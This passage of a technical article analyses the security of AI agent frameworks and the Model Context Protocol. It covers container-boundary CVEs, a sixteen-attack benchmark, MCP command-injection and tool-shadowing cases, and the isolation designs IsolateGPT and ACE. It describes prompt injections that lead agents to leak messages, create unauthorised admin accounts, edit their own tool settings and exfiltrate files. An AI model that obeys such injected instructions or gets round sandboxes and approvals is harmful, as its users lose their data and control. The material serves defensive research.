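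He also argues that NanoClaw's small size makes it easier to review. In February he put NanoClaw at about 3,000 lines of code and OpenClaw at about 400,000, with 53 configuration files and more than 70 dependencies. Nobody had reviewed all of OpenClaw, he wrote, while a competent developer could read NanoClaw in an afternoon. To keep it small, he leaves most integrations out. An owner who wants Telegram has a coding agent follow a set of instructions to add the code to the owner's copy. He argues that OpenClaw still loads the code for unused integrations, and that this code is open to attack.

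NanoClaw's home page now lists about 29,300 lines of code for NanoClaw and 434,453 for OpenClaw, a ratio of about 1 to 15, compared with about 1 to 130 before. The page still carries the claim that a reader can understand the code in an afternoon, but reading it all in four hours would require a pace of about two lines a second.

A security claim should also depend on how much of the code is trusted, rather than on the total. The Agent SDK is large, but it runs inside the container, so the host's files stay safe even if it has a flaw, which is an improvement over OpenClaw. The host program, Docker, the kernel and the vault are all trusted code. Cohen's count leaves out most of this code, as well as the library that most owners use for WhatsApp. According to Cohen, that library imitates WhatsApp's desktop program without the company's approval and can read every chat in the user's account.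 No container limits it, because it is part of the chat connection, which Cohen deliberately keeps on the host.

### Can an agent escape its container?

Cohen wrote in February that an agent "can't escape" its container "regardless of configuration". Since then, researchers have published at least four flaws in the boundary between NanoClaw's containers and its host.

The most serious flaw, listed in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) as *CVE-2026-7875* (2026), has a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The host did not properly check where the files in an agent's outbox were, so a compromised container could make the host read files elsewhere on the computer and, in some cases, delete folders. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026) described a similar mistake in the code that forwards attachments, where the host checked a file's name but not its true location. NVD's *CVE-2026-56693* (2026),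 from the same day, described how the host did not check whether an agent had the right to create other agents, so a confined agent could create new ones with container settings and contacts of its choice. Version 2.1.17 fixed both June flaws. In August, Spain's cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) listed another file-location flaw, in versions up to 2.0.64, as *CVE-2026-18991* (2026) and noted that the project had not yet responded to the report.

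None of the four required breaking Docker or the kernel. The agent stayed in its container and got the host, which has the user's full rights, to perform the forbidden action. Provos and colleagues had warned of this danger when they divided OpenSSH. Cohen also knew of it, and told Software Engineering Daily that the host collects files only from a fixed place because anything looser would be insecure. But the code enforcing such limits had holes. The current documentation describes stricter checks on the folders the host uses to pass files to an agent.

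The container also provides weaker isolation than Cohen's sentence suggests, because it shares the host's kernel. Docker Sandboxes provide stronger isolation by running each agent in a microVM. NanoCo and Docker announced a partnership to run NanoClaw in these sandboxes, and Cohen said in the announcement that security needs a "provably secure hard boundary". According to its current hardening guide, NanoClaw has no microVM option.

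The developers' later statements claim less. *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a study of attacks on agents, prints their reply of 23 May 2026. In it, they say they assume that anyone with access to an agent can take all the data it has, and that they did not count the findings as a vulnerability because nothing had reached the host. In their security documentation, they acknowledge that a manipulated agent can still post to any chat it serves, destroy its workspace, spend money through the accounts it may use, and write instructions into its memory that affect later sessions. The container protects the rest of the computer, but the safety of the mail depends on which agent the owner gives it to.

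### Four agents with four kinds of boundary

No independent test has compared NanoClaw with its rivals under the same conditions, but Pirch and colleagues ran such a test on four related agents in spring 2026. They sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four categories and tested the one with the most GitHub stars in each. OpenClaw represented agents built for broad functionality and ran in its default configuration, without a sandbox.

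IronClaw, from NEAR AI, is a security-focused rewrite in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It runs its tools as WebAssembly, compiled code that can act outside its own memory only through functions provided by the program running it. IronClaw gives the tools access to the workspace and to web addresses on a permitted list. Tools that connect through MCP run outside this sandbox.

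Nanobot represents the minimalist agents. Its developers advertised about 4,000 lines of core code, which they called 99 per cent smaller than OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues put the core loop at under 6,000 lines. The core is short because most functions are tools that use the same interface as third-party tools. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default so that the program behaves the same on Linux as on Windows and macOS.

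NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside the OpenShell sandbox. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes OpenShell as using Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a process can open; seccomp, which restricts the requests a process can make to the kernel; and a separate network with a policy on outgoing connections. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH*, the agent can write only to its own folder and temporary storage, and cannot change these limits while it runs.

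### Sixteen attacks

Each agent had its own virtual machine running Debian Linux. Pirch and colleagues restored the machine to a saved clean state before every attempt so that one attack could not affect the next. They judged whether an attack had worked by monitoring file writes and network traffic, not by the agent's reply. For this they used eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel, and extended the monitoring to every child process and container the agents started.

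The model was Qwen3.5-122b-a10b, which anyone can download. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of up to three trials. Eleven of the 16 attacks came from a second person with permission to chat with the agent, and five from a malicious skill. They fell into five groups:

- Two tested the tool interface: whether text in a file could trigger a command, and whether a skill could bring in new code and run it.
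- Five tried to cross between users, skills and the agent's memory.
- Five targeted the agent's program files, system prompt and settings, and secrets stored on the host.
- Two concerned outgoing traffic, namely messages to strangers and requests to arbitrary websites.
- Two involved tampering with logs or evading a security audit.

The table gives the successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

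| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent's files and the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing traffic | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

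OpenClaw failed every test, which surprised Pirch and colleagues because the project has a written threat model and partly enforces its rules. They blame immature code as well as OpenClaw's many features. For example, OpenClaw's security audit recognised a risky kind of function call only when it was written in one particular way.

### Why sandboxes stopped some attacks and not others

Only 2 of the 15 attacks on the agent's files and the host succeeded against the three agents with a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to small mistakes. One let an attacker change IronClaw's settings, and the other revealed NemoClaw's system prompt. Against the same three agents, 11 of the 13 attacks between users, skills and memory succeeded.

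NemoClaw shows the reason most clearly because it contains a complete OpenClaw. It blocked five attacks that worked on OpenClaw alone: four on the agent's files and the host, and one that fetched an arbitrary web page. Each of these attacks tried to get something across NemoClaw's outer boundary. All five attacks between users, skills and memory succeeded because both parties were inside that boundary. The second user's request went to the same agent, which had permission to read the first user's conversation.

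Every agent failed two of the 16 tests. Each gave one user's secret to another user and sent a message to an outsider who had never contacted it. A network rule cannot easily prevent the second failure. An agent that talks to its owner over Telegram needs a connection to Telegram's servers, and the same connection can carry a message to anyone else with a Telegram account. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend limiting which accounts an agent may contact, as well as which network addresses.

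OpenClaw's developers would probably not count all of this as a security failure, because their trust model requires separate gateways for people who do not trust each other. The experiment shows what happens when users share an agent with a colleague because they have not read that rule or do not follow it. NVIDIA says that OpenShell can give each agent its own container, network and credentials, so a NemoClaw owner could also run one sandboxed agent per person.

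Judging from its documented design, NanoClaw would probably do better on the two tests that every agent failed. People in separate groups have separate files and memory, and the host delivers messages only to contacts on an agent's list. However, two people in the same group would still share a workspace, and the June flaw that let agents create contacts weakened this restriction on messages until version 2.1.17.

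### Moving code out of the core

Nanobot shows why Pirch and colleagues want code moved out of the core to lose its privileges too. Unless the sandbox is on, Nanobot's mail or file tool can do as much damage from outside the 6,000-line core as from inside it. The code may be easier to review, which has some value, but the experiment did not measure that. Nanobot did well against attacks on the host with its sandbox on, so that result is not evidence that small programs are safer.

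Even moving code to an account with different rights may achieve little if the boundary is in the wrong place. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw's gateway under one user account and the program that executes tools under another. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compared it with plain OpenClaw and found a difference of only a few percentage points. The separate accounts prevent the tool program from using the gateway's rights, but they do not restrict what a skill does with the files and tools it is already allowed to use.

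NanoClaw meets the condition better than Nanobot because its agent loop has fewer permissions in the container than it would have on the host, and the host checks each request. Its published flaws were in those checks. When an owner adds a chat integration, the new code runs on the host with the host's permissions, which increases the amount of code that has to be correct.

### How far the scores can be trusted

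The totals are not directly comparable because the agents did not face the same attacks. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacks the features they target. Of the 12 attacks that applied to all four agents, all 12 succeeded against OpenClaw, 7 against IronClaw, 7 against NemoClaw and 4 against Nanobot, so IronClaw's apparent lead over NemoClaw disappears. Leaving out third-party skills protects an agent from malicious ones, but its owner also loses the useful ones. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* similarly attributes part of the advantage of SeClaw, another security-focused variant, to its more limited functionality.

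Nanobot's score depends on its sandbox, which Pirch and colleagues turned on because the documentation recommends it. They otherwise used recommended defaults, reasoning sensibly that most people keep them. If all five attacks on Nanobot's files and the host had succeeded without the sandbox, its total would have been 12 of 15. The scores also weight every attack equally, although overwriting the agent's program is far worse than reading its system prompt.

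The choice of model mattered more than Pirch and colleagues' summary suggests. They repeated the test on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models and concluded that many of the attacks work regardless of the model. On OpenClaw, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 with GPT-5.5. On IronClaw, it stayed at 7 with both Gemini models and fell to 6 with GPT-5.5. The two sets of results aren't comparable, because the researchers adapted some of the IronClaw attacks to the new models, as a determined attacker would, but to save money did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks. In the one additional attack that failed on IronClaw, GPT-5.5 read the other user's secret but blacked out parts of it before returning it, so the boundary had failed and only the model's redaction protected the data.

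A larger study, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that both the model and the software around it matter. It ran 205 tests on OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attempts to move from one machine to others on the network succeeded 8 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 67 per cent in KimiClaw, a version that Moonshot AI hosts. In OpenClaw, attempts to extract data succeeded 20 per cent of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4 Mini.

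Pirch and colleagues also left attacks on the web interface and on the pairing process that admits new users out of their experiment, reasoning that securing a website is a familiar problem that has little to do with agents. But the January and February attacks on OpenClaw came through a web page, and the gateway's WebSocket interface accounts for more advisories than any other part of the program. OpenClaw's result of 16 out of 16 does not include any of those flaws.

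## The Model Context Protocol: tools as child processes or network services

IronClaw, one of the four agents in that test, sandboxed its own tools but not the tools it reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol standardises the messages between an agent and its tools, and leaves sandboxing to whoever installs the tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in 2025 to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Because a developer can write a tool once and offer it to every agent that supports MCP, a mistake that the standard makes easy can appear in many products at once.

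### Two ways to reach a tool

In MCP, the agent's side is the client and the program that offers tools is the server, even if that program runs on the user's laptop. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), defines two standard transports, or ways to carry messages between client and server.

In the stdio (standard input and output) transport, the client starts the server as a child process. When a user asks for a summary of today's mail, the agent loop writes one line containing a tool's name and arguments to the mail server's input. The mail server fetches the messages and writes its answer as one line of output. The client stops the server by closing the server's input. This transport doesn't need a network port. The previous specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), advised clients to support stdio whenever possible.

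In the other transport, Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. The server behind that address may be a program on the same machine, listening on a loopback port, or a service that another company runs.

The July revision also removed protocol-level sessions, as the maintainers record in the list of changes to Model Context Protocol (2026). Until then, a client and an HTTP server could open a session, and an identifier sent with each request showed which session it belonged to. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had warned in May that an attacker who hijacked a session could impersonate the client. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues its own reference, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. A developer who accepts that reference as proof of identity would reintroduce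 the impersonation risk.

The NSA had also objected that servers could send requests to clients, reversing the usual relationship. Under the new rules for stdio, a server can request something from the user only in its reply to a client's request.

### The same mail tool in four places

A developer can also skip MCP and write the mail tool as a function inside the agent. The table compares this with three placements of an MCP server.

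| | Function in the agent | Child process | Server on a loopback port | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can connect?** | Code in the same process | The program that started it | Any program on the machine, and web pages if the server doesn't check where requests come from | Anyone who can reach the address, unless the server requires a login |
| **Whose permissions does it have?** | The agent's | Usually all of the user's | Usually all of the user's | Those its operator gives it, plus any account access the user grants |
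| **Which secrets does it see?** | Everything in the agent's memory | Credentials it receives at the start, and any file the user can read | The same as a child process | Access tokens for the account, and whatever the model sends |
| **Who can change it after approval?** | The agent's developers, through an update | The tool's publisher, through an update, and anyone who can edit the command that starts it | The same as a child process | Its operator, at any time |

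The protocol's login rules are optional and apply only to HTTP. Under the March 2025 version, which Tangled's *Model Context Protocol in OCaml* reproduces, a stdio server should instead take its credentials from the environment, a set of values that a program receives when it starts. Passing the mail password this way keeps it out of the other tools' memory, but they can still read it if the agent gets it from a file in the user's home folder.

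A remote server has no access to the home folder, but its operator can replace the tool without touching the user's machine. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists among the threats to its own product that a tool can become malicious after the user has approved it. The NSA found that many agents do not ask for consent again when a connected server changes what it can do. Users could review a tool when it is updated, but Schneider observes in *Why MCP security is different* that few people inspect what has changed.

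He also notes that MCP does not by itself identify the user behind a request, so a server with several users and broad rights may give them all the same access.

### Why a child process is rarely a sandbox

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." (An SDK is a library that developers build on, and MCP has official ones for several programming languages.) A malicious server can already run any code because the user has started it. The policy therefore doesn't count it as a vulnerability if a stdio server merely crashes or stalls the client. Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer rights has to enforce the restriction separately.

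A hostile tool in its own process can do less than a hostile OpenClaw plugin, which shares memory with the gateway and its chat credentials. Without a sandbox, though, the tool can still read the user's files and send them over the internet.

Trend Micro's *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* recommends using stdio, because it opens no port, and running the server in a container. Trend Micro sells related products, but the two measures address separate problems. The NSA suggests confining each tool with built-in operating system features, such as AppContainer on Windows, or seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux. It also recommends that administrators deny a server access to any files and internal networks it doesn't need. These restrictions take work for every tool and may break tools that legitimately need the user's files or applications. Anthropic chose to run local MCP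 servers outside the virtual machine of its desktop agent, Claude Cowork.

### Commands taken from a configuration file

An agent can start a stdio server only if its configuration contains the command to run. MCP's official libraries run that command as given, which is harmless as long as the user wrote it. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that many applications let outsiders write the command.

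According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers had begun with a feature of GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, that let developers set up their own stdio server. In several similar applications, anyone who could open the web interface could fill in that setting without logging in. Other developers had restricted which commands the setting accepted, but the researchers got around the restrictions. They also submitted a malicious test entry to 11 public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

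Attackers could exploit coding agents through prompt injection, because an agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own MCP settings. OX Security names Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but the attack worked without user action only in Windsurf. Cursor's developers replied that a user has to accept each change to the settings file. NanoClaw's developers addressed a similar problem more firmly by putting the list of permitted folders where the agent cannot write.

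OX Security estimated the flaw's reach at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download figure is a poor measure of risk because it counts every copy of the software, whether or not the resulting application lets a stranger choose the command. The firmer evidence is that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 reports to developers. They also list ten products with identifiers in the public register of vulnerabilities, nine of them distinct because two products share one. Three of the ten products had a patch when the researchers published.

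Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic considers the way stdio starts programs a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the command. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's only apparent action was to advise developers, in its security guidance, to use MCP adapters "with caution". A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, collects similar replies. The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two popular toolkits, also placed the responsibility with the application or the specification, while Google acknowledged a known issue in Gemini CLI but did not plan to fix it soon.

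Anthropic is right that a transport that runs tools as child processes has to start programs. The failure was in the applications, which let untrusted users change a setting that only the owner should control. But when so many developers make the same mistake, the library probably makes it too easy. OX Security proposes that the official libraries start only programs declared in advance in a manifest, or only commands on a permitted list. A manifest would have stopped the attacks through web forms, if the forms could not edit it. The permitted list looks weaker, because in one of the ten entries the researchers bypassed such a list in Upsonic, an agent framework, through the arguments of an allowed command.

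A change in the libraries would protect each project only after it adopted the new version, not "instantly", as OX Security says. The company has a commercial interest in the problem because it has added detection of this pattern to its products.

### A missing login and a hostile address

MCP Inspector is an official tool for testing MCP servers. The developer works in its client, and its proxy starts the server being tested. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it requests, so anyone who could reach it could make it start programs on the developer's machine (CVE-2025-49596; GitHub, *GHSA-7f8r-222p-6f5g*, 2025).

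INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 and classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*, Anthropic first heard of the flaw on 26 March 2025, and a second company, Oligo Security, reported it independently on 18 April. The advisory, published on 13 June, credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable.

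Inspector used a private stdio channel to talk to the server under test, but the developers had put a vulnerable network connection in front of it. OpenClaw's gateway later showed that an attacker on the internet can sometimes reach a loopback port through the user's browser, so a proxy that starts programs needs a login even if it accepts only local connections. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, lists failures of network binding and isolation as one of its twelve threat categories.

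A remote server can also endanger the user's own computer if the software connecting to it is flawed. One such flaw, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, a small proxy that runs on the user's computer and connects an agent to remote servers. When a server requires a login, it sends the client the address of the login page. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* describes how versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote passed that address to the operating system's shell without checking it properly. A malicious server could send an address that the shell treated partly as a command, and so run code with the user's permissions.

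The failure occurred at the boundary between data from a stranger and the code that opens web pages. A client can protect this boundary by accepting only well-formed web addresses and opening them without a shell, much as Suwansathit and colleagues recommended for OpenClaw's permitted commands. A remote tool with no helper program on the user's machine would not have exposed the machine in this way. The tool's operator could still have misused the mail account, but could not have read the home folder.

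### One tool's description, another tool's data

Tool descriptions can cause harm even when every program works as designed, whereas the attacks described so far each depend on a mistake in a program. Every MCP server sends the client a name and description for each of its tools, and the client usually puts them all into the model's context so the model can choose among the tools. The model treats the descriptions as guidance, and nothing limits a description to guidance about its own tool.

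The NSA reports a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and an unrelated malicious one. The malicious server's description influenced how the model used the WhatsApp tools, and the agent disclosed the user's messages without notice or approval. The description was harmless when the user installed the server and changed only after the second use. HashiCorp calls the general problem tool shadowing.

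Sandboxing both servers would not have prevented this, because each stayed within its permissions and their text was combined only in the model's context. Restricting where the malicious server could send data would have helped only if it had no other way to deliver the messages to its operator.

An agent can ask for the user's approval again whenever a tool's description changes, which would address descriptions switched after installation. Context isolation would keep the servers' text apart, but it would make the agent less convenient, because people connect several tools to one agent so that it can combine them.

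Narrower permissions limit the damage in either case. The NSA gives the example of the GitHub MCP server, where users had given the tools access to all their projects. A manipulated agent could read a private project and publish its contents in a public one, using a single server and only the access its owner had granted. Separate credentials for each project would have confined the agent to one project.

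### Local or remote for private data

The NSA concludes that MCP has spread faster than its security model has developed, and compares MCP to early web protocols. It advises organisations to run servers that process private data locally, to send outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specified addresses, and to separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data. It also recommends treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, logging every call, and scanning their networks for unapproved MCP servers.

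Unlike most companies that write about MCP security, the NSA has no product to sell. But its guide is for organisations with administrators, and its advice on local servers is sound only if its advice on sandboxes is also followed. Moving a mail tool from a remote server to a child process keeps the messages away from the server's operator but gives the tool's code access to the user's files. This is worthwhile if the user trusts the code more than the operator. If the code comes from an unknown publisher, a remote server with access to one mailbox may endanger less data than a local server without a sandbox. A local server with a sandbox and egress control is better than either, provided somebody maintains it. The NSA warns that several popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

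It also proposes adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages, so that nobody can alter a message in transit or replay it later. Signatures would help with remote servers but add little to a private pipe on one machine. They would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the malicious server could have signed its own description.

### One program instead of many turns

Some developers have since changed how the agent calls its tools, regardless of transport. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposes that the model write a short program that calls all the tools it needs, instead of requesting them one at a time. The program runs in a sandbox and returns only its final result to the model.

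The saving comes from text that the model would otherwise read repeatedly. Suppose the tool descriptions take up d tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and each of n tool calls returns r tokens. The loop sends the whole context again after every call, so the model reads:

total tokens = (n + 1) × d + r × n(n + 1) / 2

In a hypothetical task with ten tool calls, 5,000 tokens of tool descriptions and 2,000 tokens per result, the model reads 165,000 tokens. If it instead writes one program that makes the calls and returns a single 2,000-token result, it reads about 12,000. In Anthropic's example, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, partly because the agent loads only the descriptions it needs.

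*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, compared separate tool calls with programs that call the tools. It ran 34 tasks both ways with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, using ten MCP servers for jobs such as unit conversion, weather and Wikipedia searches. The programs consistently reduced tokens, running time and turns. Tasks that often took dozens of turns with separate calls mostly took one with a program, and the token savings grew with the number of servers involved. The study charts these savings but gives no overall percentage.

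Quality was similar in most settings. On some tasks with three servers, the programs did worse, typically because the model had left out a condition when writing the code and could not correct itself partway through. Separate turns also suited open-ended reading, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

The researchers then listed 16 classes of attack on the design:

| Stage | Classes | What can go wrong |
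|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 2 | Names of files or tools contain instructions for the model |
| Writing the program | 2 | Hostile text or error messages influence the code |
| Running the program | 3 | A tool's output becomes part of a command |
| Reading the results | 3 | False values mislead later decisions, for example about permissions |
| Effects on the system | 6 | The program sends data out, reads files beyond its task or tries to leave the sandbox |

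The last six are consequences of the other ten, not separate ways to attack the system. Several of the ten also apply to agents that call tools one at a time, so code execution does not add 16 new dangers.

The researchers tried four attacks with a malicious database server. Instructions in the material the agent read while looking for tools reversed the meaning of a query, and contradictory tool descriptions trapped the agent in a loop. These two attacks worked in both designs. The researchers reported the other two as specific to code execution. In one, a tool returned another person's access key, and the program used it to fetch the wrong records. In the other, a tool's error message contained an instruction, and when the model rewrote the failed program, it added a step that created an unauthorised administrator account.

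The division between the designs seems too sharp. A model that calls tools one at a time also reads error messages, and would have no obvious way to detect that a plausible access key belonged to somebody else. Code execution does remove the pause between steps, when a person or a check could intervene. The study has better evidence for a narrower point, that none of the four attacks had to escape the sandbox. The program used tools it was allowed to use, as the agent did in the WhatsApp case.

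On the other hand, Anthropic cites the advantage that data can pass from one tool to another without entering the model's context. For example, a program could file invoices by selecting messages with attachments and saving the files, so a malicious instruction in the text of an e-mail would never reach the model. This protection is harder to achieve for the other half of the request, summarising the day's mail, because the model has to read the messages.

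As a defence, the researchers added a second model that looked for hidden instructions in tool descriptions before the agent wrote its program, and in results and error messages afterwards. Together with a sandbox and checks on the code, it blocked all four attacks in every trial. They did not test it against attackers who knew about the defence. The second model also has to read the same hostile text as the first.

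## IsolateGPT and ACE: separating what the model reads

An operating system checks every access to a program's memory, but a model's context has no such check. An instruction in one of the user's e-mails can therefore lead the model to change the user's files, even if the mail and file tools each run in a strict sandbox.

In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, text left the context only incidentally, for example when a conversation grew too long and the agent replaced it with a summary. The research prototypes IsolateGPT and ACE separate contexts on purpose. Both deal with apps, meaning third-party tools that each have a plain-language description telling the model what the tool does.

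### A hub, and a model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS computer security conference in 2025) gives every app its own instance of the model and its own memory. The paper calls this combination a spoke, and the central program that connects the spokes a hub. The hub and spokes run as separate processes with restricted access to the kernel, and each app can contact only its own internet domain.

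One of their examples is a request to e-mail somebody a report from the user's cloud drive:

1. The hub's planner, itself a model, reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps. It picks the mail app and notes that the cloud-drive app may have to help.
2. With the user's permission, the hub starts the mail spoke and gives it the request and any stored data it needs.
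3. The mail spoke's model makes its own plan. It has a general list of functions that apps can offer, such as fetching a file, but doesn't know which apps the user has installed.
4. The spoke asks the hub for the file function. The hub returns the required format for the request and the answer, with a temporary identifier instead of the drive app's name.
5. The spoke fills in the request. If the user agrees, the hub passes it to the drive spoke, where a different model carries it out.
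6. The file returns by the same route, again with the user's permission. The user must also approve the e-mail before it goes out.

The models never send messages to each other directly. Small conventional programs handle the exchange and drop anything in the wrong format. These programs can check a date or a number, but they cannot determine whether a passage of free text is safe, so the user has to judge it. The hub warns the user when a request does not fit its own plan.

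Users can grant permission once, for a session or permanently. Permanent permission never covers irreversible actions such as sending mail or making a purchase.

### An inflated fare and a stolen document

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but one shared context. In one test, a user wanted the cheaper of two rides. A malicious app, Quick Ride, included instructions for the model to add $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail. VanillaGPT's model read both apps' instructions together and reported the inflated fare. In IsolateGPT, Quick Ride's instructions reached only Quick Ride's own model, which had no access to Metro Hail's fare. IsolateGPT compared the two fares in a separate spoke that contained no app.

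In another test, the apps were benign, but an e-mail contained instructions for the model to send the attacker a sensitive document from the user's cloud drive and then delete the evidence. The attack succeeded in VanillaGPT. It failed in IsolateGPT because the mail app had to request access to the drive, and the user refused.

The design also prevented a leak that involved no attacker. A user had told a medical app about recent heart surgery, and VanillaGPT later shared this with a flight-booking app that had asked for "personal" information. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing it. The user refused and then had to type in the details that the booking did need, an inconvenience that Wu and colleagues consider necessary.

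IsolateGPT is not designed to protect an app from its own input. If a user asks for a summary of today's thirty emails, they all go into the mail spoke's context, and a malicious one can distort the summary. It could also get the mail app to forward the other twenty-nine without involving any other spoke. Only the approval required for sending mail would stop that.

### 1,598 attacks

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a public collection of prompt injections, and added 544 designed to steal data stored in the system itself. Both systems used GPT-4. In VanillaGPT, 20.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Most of the others failed because the model detected the malicious instruction.

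In IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent of the attacks, about 120, got as far as a permission request, and every one of those requests carried a warning. Whether they succeeded depended on the user. If users approve a share *a* of such requests, then at most

attack success = 7.6% × *a*

A user who approves everything is still better off than with VanillaGPT, and one who approves a quarter of the requests faces a rate of at most 1.9 per cent. But the test contained only attacks, so it does not show how often harmless requests trigger the same warning. If they trigger it often, users will learn to click through it.

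*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on containing agents, criticizes designs like IsolateGPT for being tested only against attacks their own inventors wrote. That is too harsh on IsolateGPT, since two thirds of the attacks it was tested against came from other researchers. Rashidi's stronger objection is that nobody has compared isolation designs with permission systems on a shared benchmark. It is therefore unclear how much of IsolateGPT's protection comes from the separate contexts and how much from the permission requests.

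### Where the time goes

The separation did not reduce answer quality on 103 ordinary queries. Both systems answered correctly every time when the apps worked independently, and 95 per cent of the time when apps had to exchange data. The table shows the average time per query.

| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
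| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that isolation added less than 30 per cent to the running time for three-quarters of the queries. That result depends on the mix of queries, and 62 of the 103 used one app or none. Filing invoices from the mail needs two apps that exchange data, so it would probably take about twice as long with isolation.

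Running the apps took a few thousandths of a second. Almost all the added time went into model calls for planning and for retrieving stored information, which the hub does once and each spoke repeats. Every spoke's planner also reads the full list of functions that other apps might offer. Wu and colleagues started each spoke from scratch for every query, and expect a system that keeps its spokes running to be faster. But they granted all permissions automatically, so the times exclude the seconds a person would spend reading each request. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

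### Attacks that survive the separation

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, found three attacks that work against IsolateGPT's public code. Their paper, from Northeastern University, appeared at NDSS a year after Wu and colleagues'. They used the same two ride apps, with Quick Ride again the malicious one:

- **Planning:** Quick Ride's description persuaded the hub's planner to leave Metro Hail out, so the user saw only one fare and no sign that anything was missing.
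- **Availability:** Quick Ride returned a false warning instead of a fare. The hub stopped before it reached Metro Hail and reported a technical error.
- **Integrity:** Quick Ride's output made the hub report an inflated fare for Metro Hail, the result that IsolateGPT had prevented in Wu and colleagues' own test.

All three attacks work because a model in the hub still reads text from the apps. The planner reads their descriptions. According to Li and colleagues, a second model in the hub, the execution manager, reads each app's output and decides what to do next. Separate spokes kept Quick Ride's text away from Metro Hail's model, but the hub still received text from both apps.

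Wu and colleagues assumed that an app store would review app descriptions before users saw them. Careful review would rule out the planning attack but not the other two, because an app can produce its harmful output long after the review. They also aimed to stop a compromised app from affecting the rest of the system.

*Confused ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of apps in OpenAI's chatbot, shows that the problem extends to a widely used product. An app there can put text into the shared conversation that influences how the model uses other apps. The paper proposes giving each app a separate context and having a mediator check what the apps return, which it says would make such attacks "impossible by construction". The attacks on IsolateGPT are a reason for caution about that claim, because if the mediator is a model that reads the apps' answers, it can be attacked too.

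### ACE: planning before reading

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, avoids this meeting point by deciding on the steps before any model reads text from an app. Its abstract planner reads only the user's request and, if the developer supplies one, a trusted note about the setting. The planner first invents the apps the task needs, giving each a name, a description and input and output types. For "summarise this file", these might be an app that loads a document and another that summarises text. The planner then writes a short program that calls them, in a restricted form of Python that cannot open files, run new code or change a variable's type.

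The abstract planner does not know which apps are installed, so none of them can influence the steps. For the same reason, the planner may invent an app that matches nothing on the user's machine. *SPA* (2026), a later study of agents that plan first, points out that ACE also fails when the request contains too little information to plan from. For example, the steps for "Do what my landlord's e-mail asks" depend on a message that the planner must not read.

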